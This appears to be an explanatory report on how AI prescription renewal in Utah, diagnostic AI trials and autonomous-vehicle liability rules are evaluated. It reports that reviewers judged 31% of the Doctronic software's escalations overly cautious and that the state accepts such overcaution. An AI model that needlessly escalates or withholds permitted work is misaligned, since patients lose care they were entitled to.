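Doctors also disagree about the right answer. Everyone accepts that a car should not hit a pedestrian, but two competent doctors may differ on whether a patient needs a blood test before the next refill.

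Because medical errors are poorly counted, the evidence comes in three kinds. Agreement measures how often the software and a doctor make the same choice. Accuracy measures how often the software matches a reference standard, which is more reliable than an ordinary doctor's opinion. Outcome evidence measures whether patients end up healthier. Agreement is the weakest of the three because it treats doctors' choices as correct. If doctors are right 90% of the time, software that made no mistakes would agree with them only 90% of the time, while software that copied all their choices, including the mistakes, would agree every time.

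### How Utah approved automatic renewals

Doctronic runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. It applied to Utah's regulatory sandbox, a program in which the state suspends certain rules so that a company can test a new technology. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025.

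Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The software's top diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. The results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

The two percentages suggest that matching the treatment plan was an easy test, since in at least 18% of the visits the software and the doctor agreed on the treatment but disagreed on the diagnosis. That may be harmless, because many sore throats get the same advice whatever the cause. Urgent care also differs from renewing prescriptions. It deals with new complaints, while a safe renewal depends on what has changed since the last prescription, such as the patient's kidney function or a new drug from another doctor.

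A renewal costs $4. The list has about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, and the patient then answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent tests. The software can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

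The agreement has three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
2. For the next 1,000, the software sends renewals directly and a doctor reviews each one afterward.
3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company checks only a tenth of cases.

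The agreement lists what the company must measure before it moves to the next phase, but sets no pass marks. In phase one, the company must measure the share of requests the software approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The approval rate is a poor test of safety, because software that approved everything would score 100%.

The state has since tightened the rule for leaving phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Under the old rule, 250 uneventful renewals of allergy pills could have counted toward allowing blood thinners to be renewed without prior review.

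### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. The table converts the percentages into cases per 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Cases per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 720 |
| – first doctor agreed | 655 |
| – first doctor wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| – neither doctor approved | 22 |
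| Software passed the case to a doctor | 280 |
| – doctor agreed with this | 193 |
| – doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and for 97% of them, at least one of two reviewers considered renewal appropriate. Reviewers called 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

The 97% figure is generous because a second doctor looked only at cases in which the first had asked for more information, so a second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. In 6% of cases, the first doctor objected and the second did not. If the second doctors had seen every case and objected as often as the first, they would also have objected in about 6% of cases that the first had approved. Both doctors would then have approved only about 85% of the recommendations.

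On the same assumption, two doctors would agree about 88% of the time, which is close to the 91% agreement between the first doctor and the software. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, likewise reports that reviewers agree with the software as often as with one another. The software seems to agree with a Doctronic doctor about as often as another Doctronic doctor would, which is encouraging, but agreement doesn't show how often any of them is wrong.

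The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the software had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new drug and the software failed to find it, the reviewer would probably miss it too. An independent reviewer with the patient's full medical record could catch such mistakes. The state has begun an independent review.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. But in its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state welcomes overcaution in a new system and says "we aren't rushing" to reduce it. If Doctronic loosens the system, the record from the first five months will come from stricter software than the version in use.

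### Why the results can't rule out rare harm

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites state data that reporters obtained and the Utah radio station KUER published. Through September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. That is less than 26%, far below the 72% in the state's results, so the two percentages presumably use different denominators. Some patients may have given up, or asked for drugs that were not on the list, before the software made a recommendation.

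Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. By the rule of three, 600 renewals without harm would be consistent with a harm rate as high as 1 in 200. Suppose, as a guess, that doctors' renewals seriously harm 1 patient in 10,000. Software ten times as dangerous would still have a 55% chance of seriously harming nobody in 600 renewals. To show that its software was no more dangerous than doctors, the company would need about 30,000 renewals without serious harm, and someone would have to find out what happened to each patient.

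At present, nobody has to do that. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who starts bleeding will probably go to a hospital, and may never tell the company. The record of early renewals also reflects supervision by doctors, who could stop a bad one.

The average also combines drugs with very different risks. Six hundred renewals spread over 190 drugs would be about three each, and the danger is concentrated in a few drugs. A mistake with an allergy pill rarely matters much, but one with a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. The new rule for advancing cannot exclude an alarming harm rate for blood thinners, because even 250 harmless renewals in a group would be consistent with a rate of 1 in 83.

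### The medical board's objections

In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses and watch for side effects and interactions. They also considered themselves best placed to judge whether a refill meets the standard of care, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The board had learned of the program only after it launched. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's head, Alan Smith, says he was told "no, you don’t have a say in it." The article also reports that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the program is a doctor.

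The state refused to suspend the service. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that practicing medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They called the board's role advisory but invited it to help evaluate the data. The doctor's approval was a good answer for patients using the service that April, but a weaker one to the board's worry that the software would renew drugs without necessary clinical oversight, as the later phases might allow.

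Some of the board's concerns did lead to changes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, along with similar drugs. For three drugs that prevent clots, it proposed questions about bleeding before every refill, current laboratory results and a doctor's visit at about day 90. It also asked for a blood test for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug. The proposed laboratory checks suggest that the original list included some drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, although the memo defends the pilot partly on the ground that its list excludes them.

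The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, and formed a working group with the board. Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, and it needed a new decision from the office to continue. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients. If only renewals completed by the AI count toward the 250 needed in each drug group, at most two groups could have qualified for phase two by the end of September.

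Utah is meanwhile allowing AI to do more. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's software issues first prescriptions for acne creams. Doctors approve the first 100 patients' prescriptions before the software issues them. For the next 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions without prior approval, and doctors review them daily.

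Before the software in these newer pilots can move to lighter review, it must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", such as pregnancy. A perfect score on hard stops is less reassuring if few patients have one. If 30 patients should trigger a stop and the software catches all 30, it could still miss as many as 1 in 10 over the long run.

### Eye screening and a better answer key

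Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but early treatment prevents much of the vision loss. In 2018 American regulators authorized IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a doctor interpreting them, whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. The decision followed a trial that Abràmoff and colleagues published that year as *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*.

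The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a short training course. Specialists at an independent reading center then graded each patient's eyes using wider photographs and a scan of the retina's layers, neither of which the software had. The doctors in Utah, by contrast, had only what the software had collected.

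The investigators decided in advance that, to pass, the system had to detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly clear at least 82.5% of the others. Among the 819 patients with usable results, it detected 87.2% of the first group and cleared 90.7% of the second. It missed about 25 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease. Because that group was small, chance could have affected the result, and the true detection rate could have been anywhere from about 82% to 91%. The system therefore met the detection requirement in the trial, but the trial did not prove that its long-run rate was above 85%.

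These thresholds were absolute, and the trial did not compare the machine's performance with that of doctors. In older studies, eye specialists examining patients directly found only about a third to three-quarters of the cases that reading centers found, so the system may well detect more disease than the usual examination. The next yearly screening may also catch a case that the first one missed. If misses were independent, two screenings would overlook fewer than 2% of cases, but the software might miss the same unusual eye every year.

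The task is also unusually easy to check. The software makes one kind of decision from one kind of image, and a positive result leads to an appointment rather than a drug. A prescription system has to make many kinds of decisions about 190 drugs, and no reading center can supply the correct answers to check them against.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

Microsoft tested a much broader skill in a study that *Science* published in October 2026. Its MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system made the correct diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

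These are large differences, and the emergency cases are good evidence that the system can do more than solve medical puzzles. Choosing questions and tests is also closer to real practice than answering an exam question that already contains all the relevant facts. The study is a strong reason to consult such a system for a second opinion on a difficult diagnosis.

The study is weaker evidence for letting the system treat patients unsupervised. Nobody can be harmed in a simulation, so the study measures accuracy and not outcomes. Real patients forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and sometimes get worse before a test result arrives. A generalist with a very hard case would usually call a specialist, so the 36% baseline understates the care such patients would receive.

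In an emergency department, the exact diagnosis often matters less than spotting the few patients who are in danger. A doctor who can't name the cause of someone's chest pain may still keep the patient in the hospital overnight. A wrong diagnosis from the software might be just as harmless, or it might lead to a patient with a heart attack being sent home. To compare the harm, researchers would have to weigh the software's errors (20%) and the physicians' (53%) by their consequences. The headline figures also compare the software with physicians who didn't have it, so they can't show whether a doctor's corrections make the software worse, as Emanuel and Baker-Butler claim.

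### Trials that measured patients' health

A better diagnosis helps only if it changes what happens to the patient. In the Kenyan trial, better written diagnoses did not lower the rate of treatment failure.

A trial in Taiwan had a better result. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), Lin and colleagues tested software that reads electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and alerts the doctor when a hospital patient seems likely to die soon. Among the 15,965 patients in the trial, 3.6% of those whose doctors could receive alerts died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference of about 7 deaths per 1,000 patients. Most of the benefit was among patients the software classified as high-risk.

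Deaths can be counted easily, without a panel of doctors to agree on the right decision, so the trial is much stronger evidence of benefit than any agreement rate. But the margin of error on the 17% reduction in deaths ran from 1% to 30%. The software only identified patients who needed attention, and doctors decided what to do for them. The trial therefore supports giving doctors the alerts, but a system that ordered treatment by itself would need its own trial.

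### When the alternative is no care

Software that renews prescriptions less safely than a doctor might still reduce harm if many of its users would otherwise have no doctor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that serious harm comes to 1 in 10,000 patients when doctors renew the drug, 2 when the software does, and 20 when patients go without it. The software would then reduce harm overall if more than 1 in 19 of its users would otherwise have gone without.

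Automatic screening can greatly increase the share of patients who have their eyes examined. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf and colleagues (2024) studied 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered an automatic examination at the diabetes clinic had one, but only 22% of those told to see an eye specialist in the usual way did so within six months. The software decided alone who needed a specialist. Even an automatic examination that misses 13% of cases will find far more disease than a specialist examination that most patients never have. However, the trial measured completed examinations, not whether anyone's sight was saved.

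Similar reasoning supports Utah's pilot. Mello (2026) argues in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that cost and travel keep many patients from renewing their prescriptions, and that the pilot should be analyzed rather than dismissed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 22% of adults in the state have no primary-care provider. It adds that ordinary renewals are often cursory. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of requests, and pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from dispensing records alone.

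The memo describes the limits of this comparison. A local pharmacist may know the patient, and a doctor in an emergency department can examine them. Missing records matter most in the long-term care that Doctronic provides. Supporters also cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, but easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, a figure that includes people who can't afford the drug. The service also can't help someone who never had a prescription.

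So the argument depends on how many users would otherwise have gone without, which the pilot has not yet measured. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, officials say they have no robust evidence of benefit, but plan to study adherence and other outcomes later. Some users probably have a doctor and find a $4 renewal more convenient. For them the right baseline is the doctor, and convenience has to justify any added risk.

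The alternative to the software can also be improved. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record or provide a free video visit, but decided that this would exclude too many people. It recommended that the company offer these options and record why patients refuse them. Once a free video visit is available, patients who don't use the software have an option other than no care, unless they can't or won't use the visit.

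### Licensing software like a doctor

In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that states and federal regulators should license medical AI somewhat as states license clinicians. Bressman thinks the rules for medical devices suit software with one task, such as reading a scan. A generative model can interpret tests, choose doses and counsel patients, which is more like a clinician's work. Bressman wants common entry standards and continuing surveillance, and warns that passing a medical exam is no longer a meaningful test, because a model can do well on it and still produce made-up facts or answers that agree with a patient's mistaken beliefs.

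Utah officials have listed a version of this among four long-term options. Federal regulators would evaluate the software's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce standards afterward. A residency could provide far more evidence than 250 prescriptions. It would also let a regulator gradually allow the software to do more, as hospitals do with new doctors.

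But an examiner can infer much more from a doctor's test score than from a model's. A person who passes medical exams and completes years of training usually has many ordinary abilities that nobody tested, while software may get a difficult diagnosis right and fail at something easy. A mistaken license for a widely used AI system would also affect all its patients. If 1% of new doctors are dangerous, roughly 1% of new doctors' patients will have a dangerous one, but if the AI system has a 1% chance of being dangerous, there is a 1% chance that all its patients do. A major update could also change the licensed system so much that it is more like a different practitioner.

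A license for software would therefore have to be narrower than a doctor's. In the United States, a medical license generally covers all of medicine, and regulators rely on doctors to know their limits. A regulator could license software for one task at a time, set the pass marks in advance, and require a new test after any major change. This would resemble the approval of the eye-screening system.

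Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. But Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state sandbox can waive state rules but not federal ones, so software such as Nolla's may still need federal approval as a medical device. Utah says its pilots do not interfere with federal authority.

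## Who pays when the machine fails, and does that change the threshold?

When a driverless car injures someone, the company behind it or its insurer usually pays. A good safety record means fewer such payments, but it rarely excuses a company from paying for a particular careless act. Utah has been an exception since May 2026. Liability also affects when a company can profitably deploy a machine, so a car that is ready to sell under one legal system may be too risky to sell under another.

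### One injury under three rules

Suppose a robotaxi runs a red light and breaks a pedestrian's leg. Her medical bills, lost wages and pain come to $200,000. The company's cars injure people 80% less often per mile than human drivers do.

*Mind the Gaps* (2025) explains that under negligence law, the pedestrian must prove that she was hurt, that someone owed her a duty of care, that they breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. She could easily prove this against a human driver, because American courts generally treat breaking a traffic law without an excuse as careless in itself. This is harder with a robotaxi because software has no legal duties, so she would have to show that people at the company were careless, for instance by releasing the software without proper tests.

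Product liability is about the car rather than anyone's conduct. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes two tests that Florida's courts, for example, use for defective design. Under one, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which is probably true of a car that runs red lights. Under the other, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. To show that, the pedestrian may need experts to examine the software, and they could cost more than the $200,000 at stake.

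Under pure strict liability, the company pays simply because its car caused the injury. Lawyers often call product liability strict too, because the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she still has to prove a defect. The difference matters most when nothing went wrong with the driving. If the pedestrian stepped out too late for any car to stop, the company would probably owe nothing under the first two rules. Under pure strict liability it would owe her damages, though the law might reduce her award for her own part in the crash.

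The company's record doesn't defeat the red-light claim under any of these rules. It might come up in an argument about the car's design, but the design is usually compared with a better design for the same car, not with human drivers.

### Why a good record does not excuse a careless act

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, propose a legal category called the "computer driver" to make the pedestrian's case as simple as it would be against a human driver (Widen and Koopman, 2023, *Winning the Imitation Game*). A court would ask whether the computer drove as carefully as an attentive, sober person would have. If it did not, the manufacturer would be liable for negligence. The pedestrian would only have to show that the light was red and the car drove through it.

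*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a licensed driver who falls asleep in a reclining seat that the manufacturer supplied for naps. The car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, and the police arrest the driver. Koopman and Widen propose holding the manufacturer responsible instead. They also argue that the car's overall record should not affect the verdict, since "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A clean history may earn a human offender a lighter penalty, but it has no bearing on whether the offender ran the light.

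Software complicates this comparison because it applies one policy to every trip. Suppose an update makes the cars brake earlier, which prevents ten collisions and causes one. The company must pay for the one, but it gets credit for the improvement because it no longer has to pay for the ten. Waymo's cars have been in about 840 fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have been over the same distance, and the company saves whatever it would have owed for those.

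A computer can react faster than any person, so it could meet the human standard of care and still fail to avoid a crash that was well within its abilities. Koopman and Widen would keep product liability available for injuries that their rule does not cover.

Negligence law also doesn't apply when a car passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody. *Self-Driving Vehicles*, an overview by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that California police have been able since July 2026 to send a company a notice for any traffic violation its self-driving car commits, and that the state considers these notices when it decides on permits.

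### Utah makes the record a defense

Utah has taken the opposite view from Koopman and Widen. The Utah Legislature's *Autonomous Systems Amendments* (2026) bars suits for ordinary negligence against the maker of a fully automated driving system. Anyone claiming that the system was defective must prove both that a reasonable alternative design existed and that the system causes more injuries overall than people doing the same task. The maker can also defeat a defect claim by showing that the system reduces injuries overall.

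In exchange, victims can bring a claim without proving carelessness or a defect. They only have to show that the system was driving and was a direct cause of the injury. But each victim can recover at most $100,000, including legal costs, and winning this claim rules out any other. The pedestrian with the broken leg would therefore get half of her $200,000, less whatever her lawyer charged. Someone with $30,000 of injuries could do better than under ordinary negligence law, because the case would be cheap to bring, but a victim with a $2 million brain injury would get 5% of the loss.

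The defense has the weaknesses of any single overall rate. It counts injuries regardless of severity, and the statute doesn't say which drivers, roads or period to use for the comparison. A company could know that its cars drove past school buses and still defeat a claim about that defect, as long as its cars injured fewer people overall than human drivers. The victim has to prove that the system is worse than human drivers, so a fleet that has driven too few miles to prove anything also gets some protection.

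In KPCW's *Utah lawmakers approve legal framework for driverless cars, hoping to attract companies* (2026), Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law, said that companies can't gauge their liability for untested technology and that more certainty would make Utah attractive to them. Jake Lee of the Utah Association for Justice replied that there wasn't enough safety data to know whether the law struck the right balance. He welcomed the review planned before the liability provisions expire in July 2030.

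### How liability moves a company's threshold

Suppose human drivers cause 20 cents of harm per mile, and a robotaxi company earns 5 cents per mile before it pays for injuries. A positive risk balance requires the cars to cause no more than 20 cents of harm per mile. The company's threshold depends on how much of the harm it has to pay for.

| Share of the harm the company pays for | Most harm per mile at which it breaks even | Compared with human drivers |
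|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 cents | 2.5 times as much |
| 25% | 20 cents | The same |
| 50% | 10 cents | Half |
| 100% | 5 cents | A quarter |

A company that pays for a tenth of the harm its cars cause can profit from cars far more dangerous than the drivers they replace, so it may deploy them too early. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it would have to wait until its cars were 75% safer than those drivers. Cars that halved the harm would save the public 10 cents a mile, but the company would lose 5 cents a mile because nobody pays it for preventing injuries.

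This calculation assumes that customers won't pay more for a ride to avoid the cost of their own crashes. If drivers paid for all the harm they caused, giving up driving would spare them 20 cents a mile, and the company could add that much to its fares. Under full liability it would then break even at 25 cents of harm a mile, the same limit as under the delegation rule, which counts the saving as well as the harm. But many drivers have little insurance and few assets. If they pay for only a quarter of the harm they cause, a company that pays for all of its harm breaks even at 10 cents. If the company also pays for only a quarter, it breaks even at 40 cents. Full liability therefore works best when the drivers the machine replaces are also fully liable.

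A company may pay for only part of the harm its machine causes because a law caps damages, as Utah's does, because victims can't prove what happened, or because the company runs out of money. Greenberg Traurig lists California, Nevada and Arizona as requiring more than $5 million of insurance for driverless testing. Waymo's parent company could pay much more than that, but a start-up whose software caused a string of serious crashes might be unable to.

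### Britain and the European Union

Britain separates the victim's compensation from the decision about who was at fault. Under a 2018 law, when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first, so the victim would not have to examine the car's software to be compensated. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible.

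The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an authorized company to answer for how each approved vehicle drives itself. The government can fine that company, order it to fix a problem or suspend its authorization. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", whom the state cannot prosecute for the way the car drives itself. The user still has duties such as arranging insurance, and must take over within a set period when the car requests it. If there is no such user, a licensed operator has its own duties. Managers can face criminal charges if the company hides safety information. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

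Under this division, a company can use the safety record to help show that its cars meet the Act's "careful and competent" standard, but the record does not reduce what the insurer owes a pedestrian.

The EU relies more on product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but they don't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Evidence that a machine crashes less often than human drivers is not a defense in itself.

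The directive makes a defect easier to prove when the evidence is inside a computer. A court can order a company to disclose its evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, which might include a car running a red light in clear weather. Companies remain liable for faults that their own updates introduce, even if the car was safe when it left the factory. They can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, although member states may limit this defense.

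| | Whom the injured pedestrian claims from | What she has to show | Limit on her award | Whether a better record than human drivers defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, simple claim | The car's owner or dispatcher | The system was driving and caused the injury | $100,000 | No |
| Utah, product claim | The maker | A defect, a better design and more injuries overall than people cause | $1 million for pain and similar losses, except in a death | Yes |
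| Britain | The insurer | The car was driving itself and caused the accident | None for injuries | No |
| EU directive | The maker | A defect that caused the injury | None | No |

### When a supervisor takes the blame

When a person is supposed to watch the machine, the company can blame that person if the machine fails. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

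In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash involving its Autopilot system. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have limited where drivers could use Autopilot, checked with a camera that they were watching the road, and braked for hazards outside its lane. Tesla replied that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". The case concerned this car's design and warnings, so a low crash rate for Autopilot in general would not have answered the claim.

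The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July to overturn it, or at least to reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would cut them to about $128 million. No ruling had been reported by early December. A Florida bill to limit makers' liability for such systems had failed in March.

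Business groups, including an insurance association, defend Tesla on economic grounds in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce brief. They say that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They argue that if a company that adds one safety feature can owe $243 million for leaving out others, companies will add fewer. This is the risk of late deployment from the table above, and it is real. But Tesla was partly responsible for drivers' trust in the system. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* describes a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, argues that makers should share the responsibility when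 they win drivers' trust with such marketing and the trust proves misplaced.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a machine fails, as the front of a car absorbs an impact. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber's poor safety practices had contributed. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

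If companies are fully liable for driverless crashes, a rule that always blames the supervisor also gives them a reason to keep a person in the seat, even one who is too bored to help. Widen and Koopman's *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* proposes rules for when responsibility passes between computer and human, and limits on when a court can blame the human. Without such rules, a car could hand back control a second before a crash and leave its driver responsible. Greenberg Traurig reports that some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 systems, which rely on takeover requests, because of the liability.

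### What insurers can learn from claims

Insurers have a financial reason to measure risk accurately. According to Insurance Journal (2023), their records can be better than police files for comparing drivers because people report claims more often and to more consistent standards. Unlike a count of all crashes, a liability claim also suggests that someone thought the insured car was at fault.

Swiss Re has studied Waymo's insurance claims twice, in a partnership that Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes as unpaid. The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found no injury claims. The partners reported this as a 100% reduction, but average drivers would have had only about four claims over that distance. According to Waymo (2024), the second study covered 25.3 million miles, also looked at newer cars, and drew its human baseline from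 more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles.

| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72% to 99% |

Even the low end of the injury range is a large improvement. But to set a premium, an insurer also has to know how much each claim will cost, and two claims give little evidence of that. One verdict the size of Tesla's would come to $9.60 a mile over 25.3 million miles, and still 90 cents a mile over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026.

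Insurers usually deal with thin data by blending a customer's own claims with those of similar customers. One traditional rule gives the customer's claims full weight once there are about 1,082 of them. Below that, the weight is the square root of the number of claims divided by 1,082. Waymo's two injury claims would get a weight of 4%. If the similar customers are human drivers, its premium for injuries would fall by only about 4%, although the data suggest a reduction of at least 72%. The rule suits ordinary drivers, whose records differ from the average mostly by luck, but it lowers the premium of a very safe machine too slowly, because safer machines produce fewer claims. A more flexible method would give more weight to the 24 expected claims that didn't happen.

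Common-mode failures make pricing harder still, because one bad update could bring an insurer claims from a whole fleet at once.

The cost of claims also depends on the law. If a state capped awards at $100,000, that cost would fall even if the cars drove exactly as before. An insurer could reasonably charge less there, but the lower premium would not be evidence of safer driving.

### Doctronic's insurance and Utah's waiver

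Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers its prescription software much as it would cover a doctor. The state has promised not to enforce certain rules on professional conduct against the pilot as long as the company keeps to its agreement. That promise does not by itself stop an injured patient from suing.

Mello notes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system. American courts have often refused to enforce such terms in medical care, but nobody has tested them in court for a $4 prescription renewal by software. Malpractice insurance pays only what the insured person or company legally owes, so if a court upheld the disclaimer, the policy would be worth much less to patients.

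The policy is also weak evidence that the software is safe, because the insurer can cap its payments and had almost no claims history. If a serious injury costs $300,000 and the software seriously harms 1 patient in 10,000, the guess used earlier for doctors, the expected cost of harm is $30 per renewal, more than seven times the $4 fee. The fee would cover this cost only if serious injuries were rarer than 1 in 75,000, before any other expenses. At 1 in 200, the highest rate consistent with Doctronic's record so far, the expected cost would be $1,500 per renewal.

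Doctors don't pay for all the harm they cause either. In a 1991 study of New York hospitals, Localio and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. A premium based on claims against doctors would therefore reflect only a small part of the harm.

### When the law pushes doctors to defer

Liability can also force a handover. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) argues that once software is better than doctors at a kind of diagnosis, malpractice law will require doctors to use it. The paper counts software as better if it is more accurate by a statistically significant margin and neither misses more disease nor raises more false alarms.

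The argument that hospitals could have a duty to use diagnostic software starts from two cases decided by the American judge Learned Hand. In 1928 the tugboat *T.J. Hooper* went to sea without a working radio, and its crew missed the storm warnings. Most coastal operators did not customarily carry radios, but Hand ruled that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device. In a later case he held that failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If a $5 software check prevents one missed cancer in every 10,000 scans, and each missed cancer does $500,000 of harm, the check prevents an average of $50 of harm per scan. Under Hand's rule, a hospital that skips it is negligent. Courts have been more cautious with doctors, whom they traditionally judge by what other doctors do, so a duty to use the software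 might arise only after many hospitals had bought it.

Suppose the software is usually right, but a doctor has noticed something about one patient and is 70% sure that it is wrong this time. The patient would be better off if the doctor overruled it. But overruling it carries a 30% chance of an error that the doctor must defend against a lawyer's claim that they ignored a better diagnostician. Deferring carries a 70% chance of error, but the doctor can blame the software and say that they followed accepted practice. Froomkin and colleagues call overruling the machine "a terrible malpractice risk".

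They worry that once doctors stopped taking that risk, medical records would contain mostly the results of the machine's own decisions, so nobody would learn whether a different diagnosis or treatment would have worked better. Fewer doctors would have the skill to notice a better option. They propose that the law require a doctor's meaningful participation, and accept that this would give up much of the saving from automation. Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who think that doctors' corrections make good software worse, would presumably welcome the pressure on doctors to stop taking that risk.

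The prediction depends on courts accepting diagnostic accuracy as proof of better care. A doctor who is sued could make a good counterargument from the Kenyan trial, in which written diagnoses improved but treatment failures did not fall. The proposed remedy also has a problem, because a doctor who approves a hundred recommendations an hour is not really taking part in the decisions. If the law requires a doctor's signature but not enough time to think, the doctor becomes another nominal supervisor who takes the blame.

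### When a threshold can move between liability systems

A threshold for handing over control transfers most easily between places where the same party controls the machine and pays for its failures, and where victims can prove what happened about equally often. A robotaxi company that expands from one British city to another keeps the same insurer-first rule, regulator and kind of driving log. Its costs per injury should be similar, so liability gives it no reason to demand more or less safety in the second city. If it expands from California to Utah, the cap there may make it profitable to run cars that would lose money in California.

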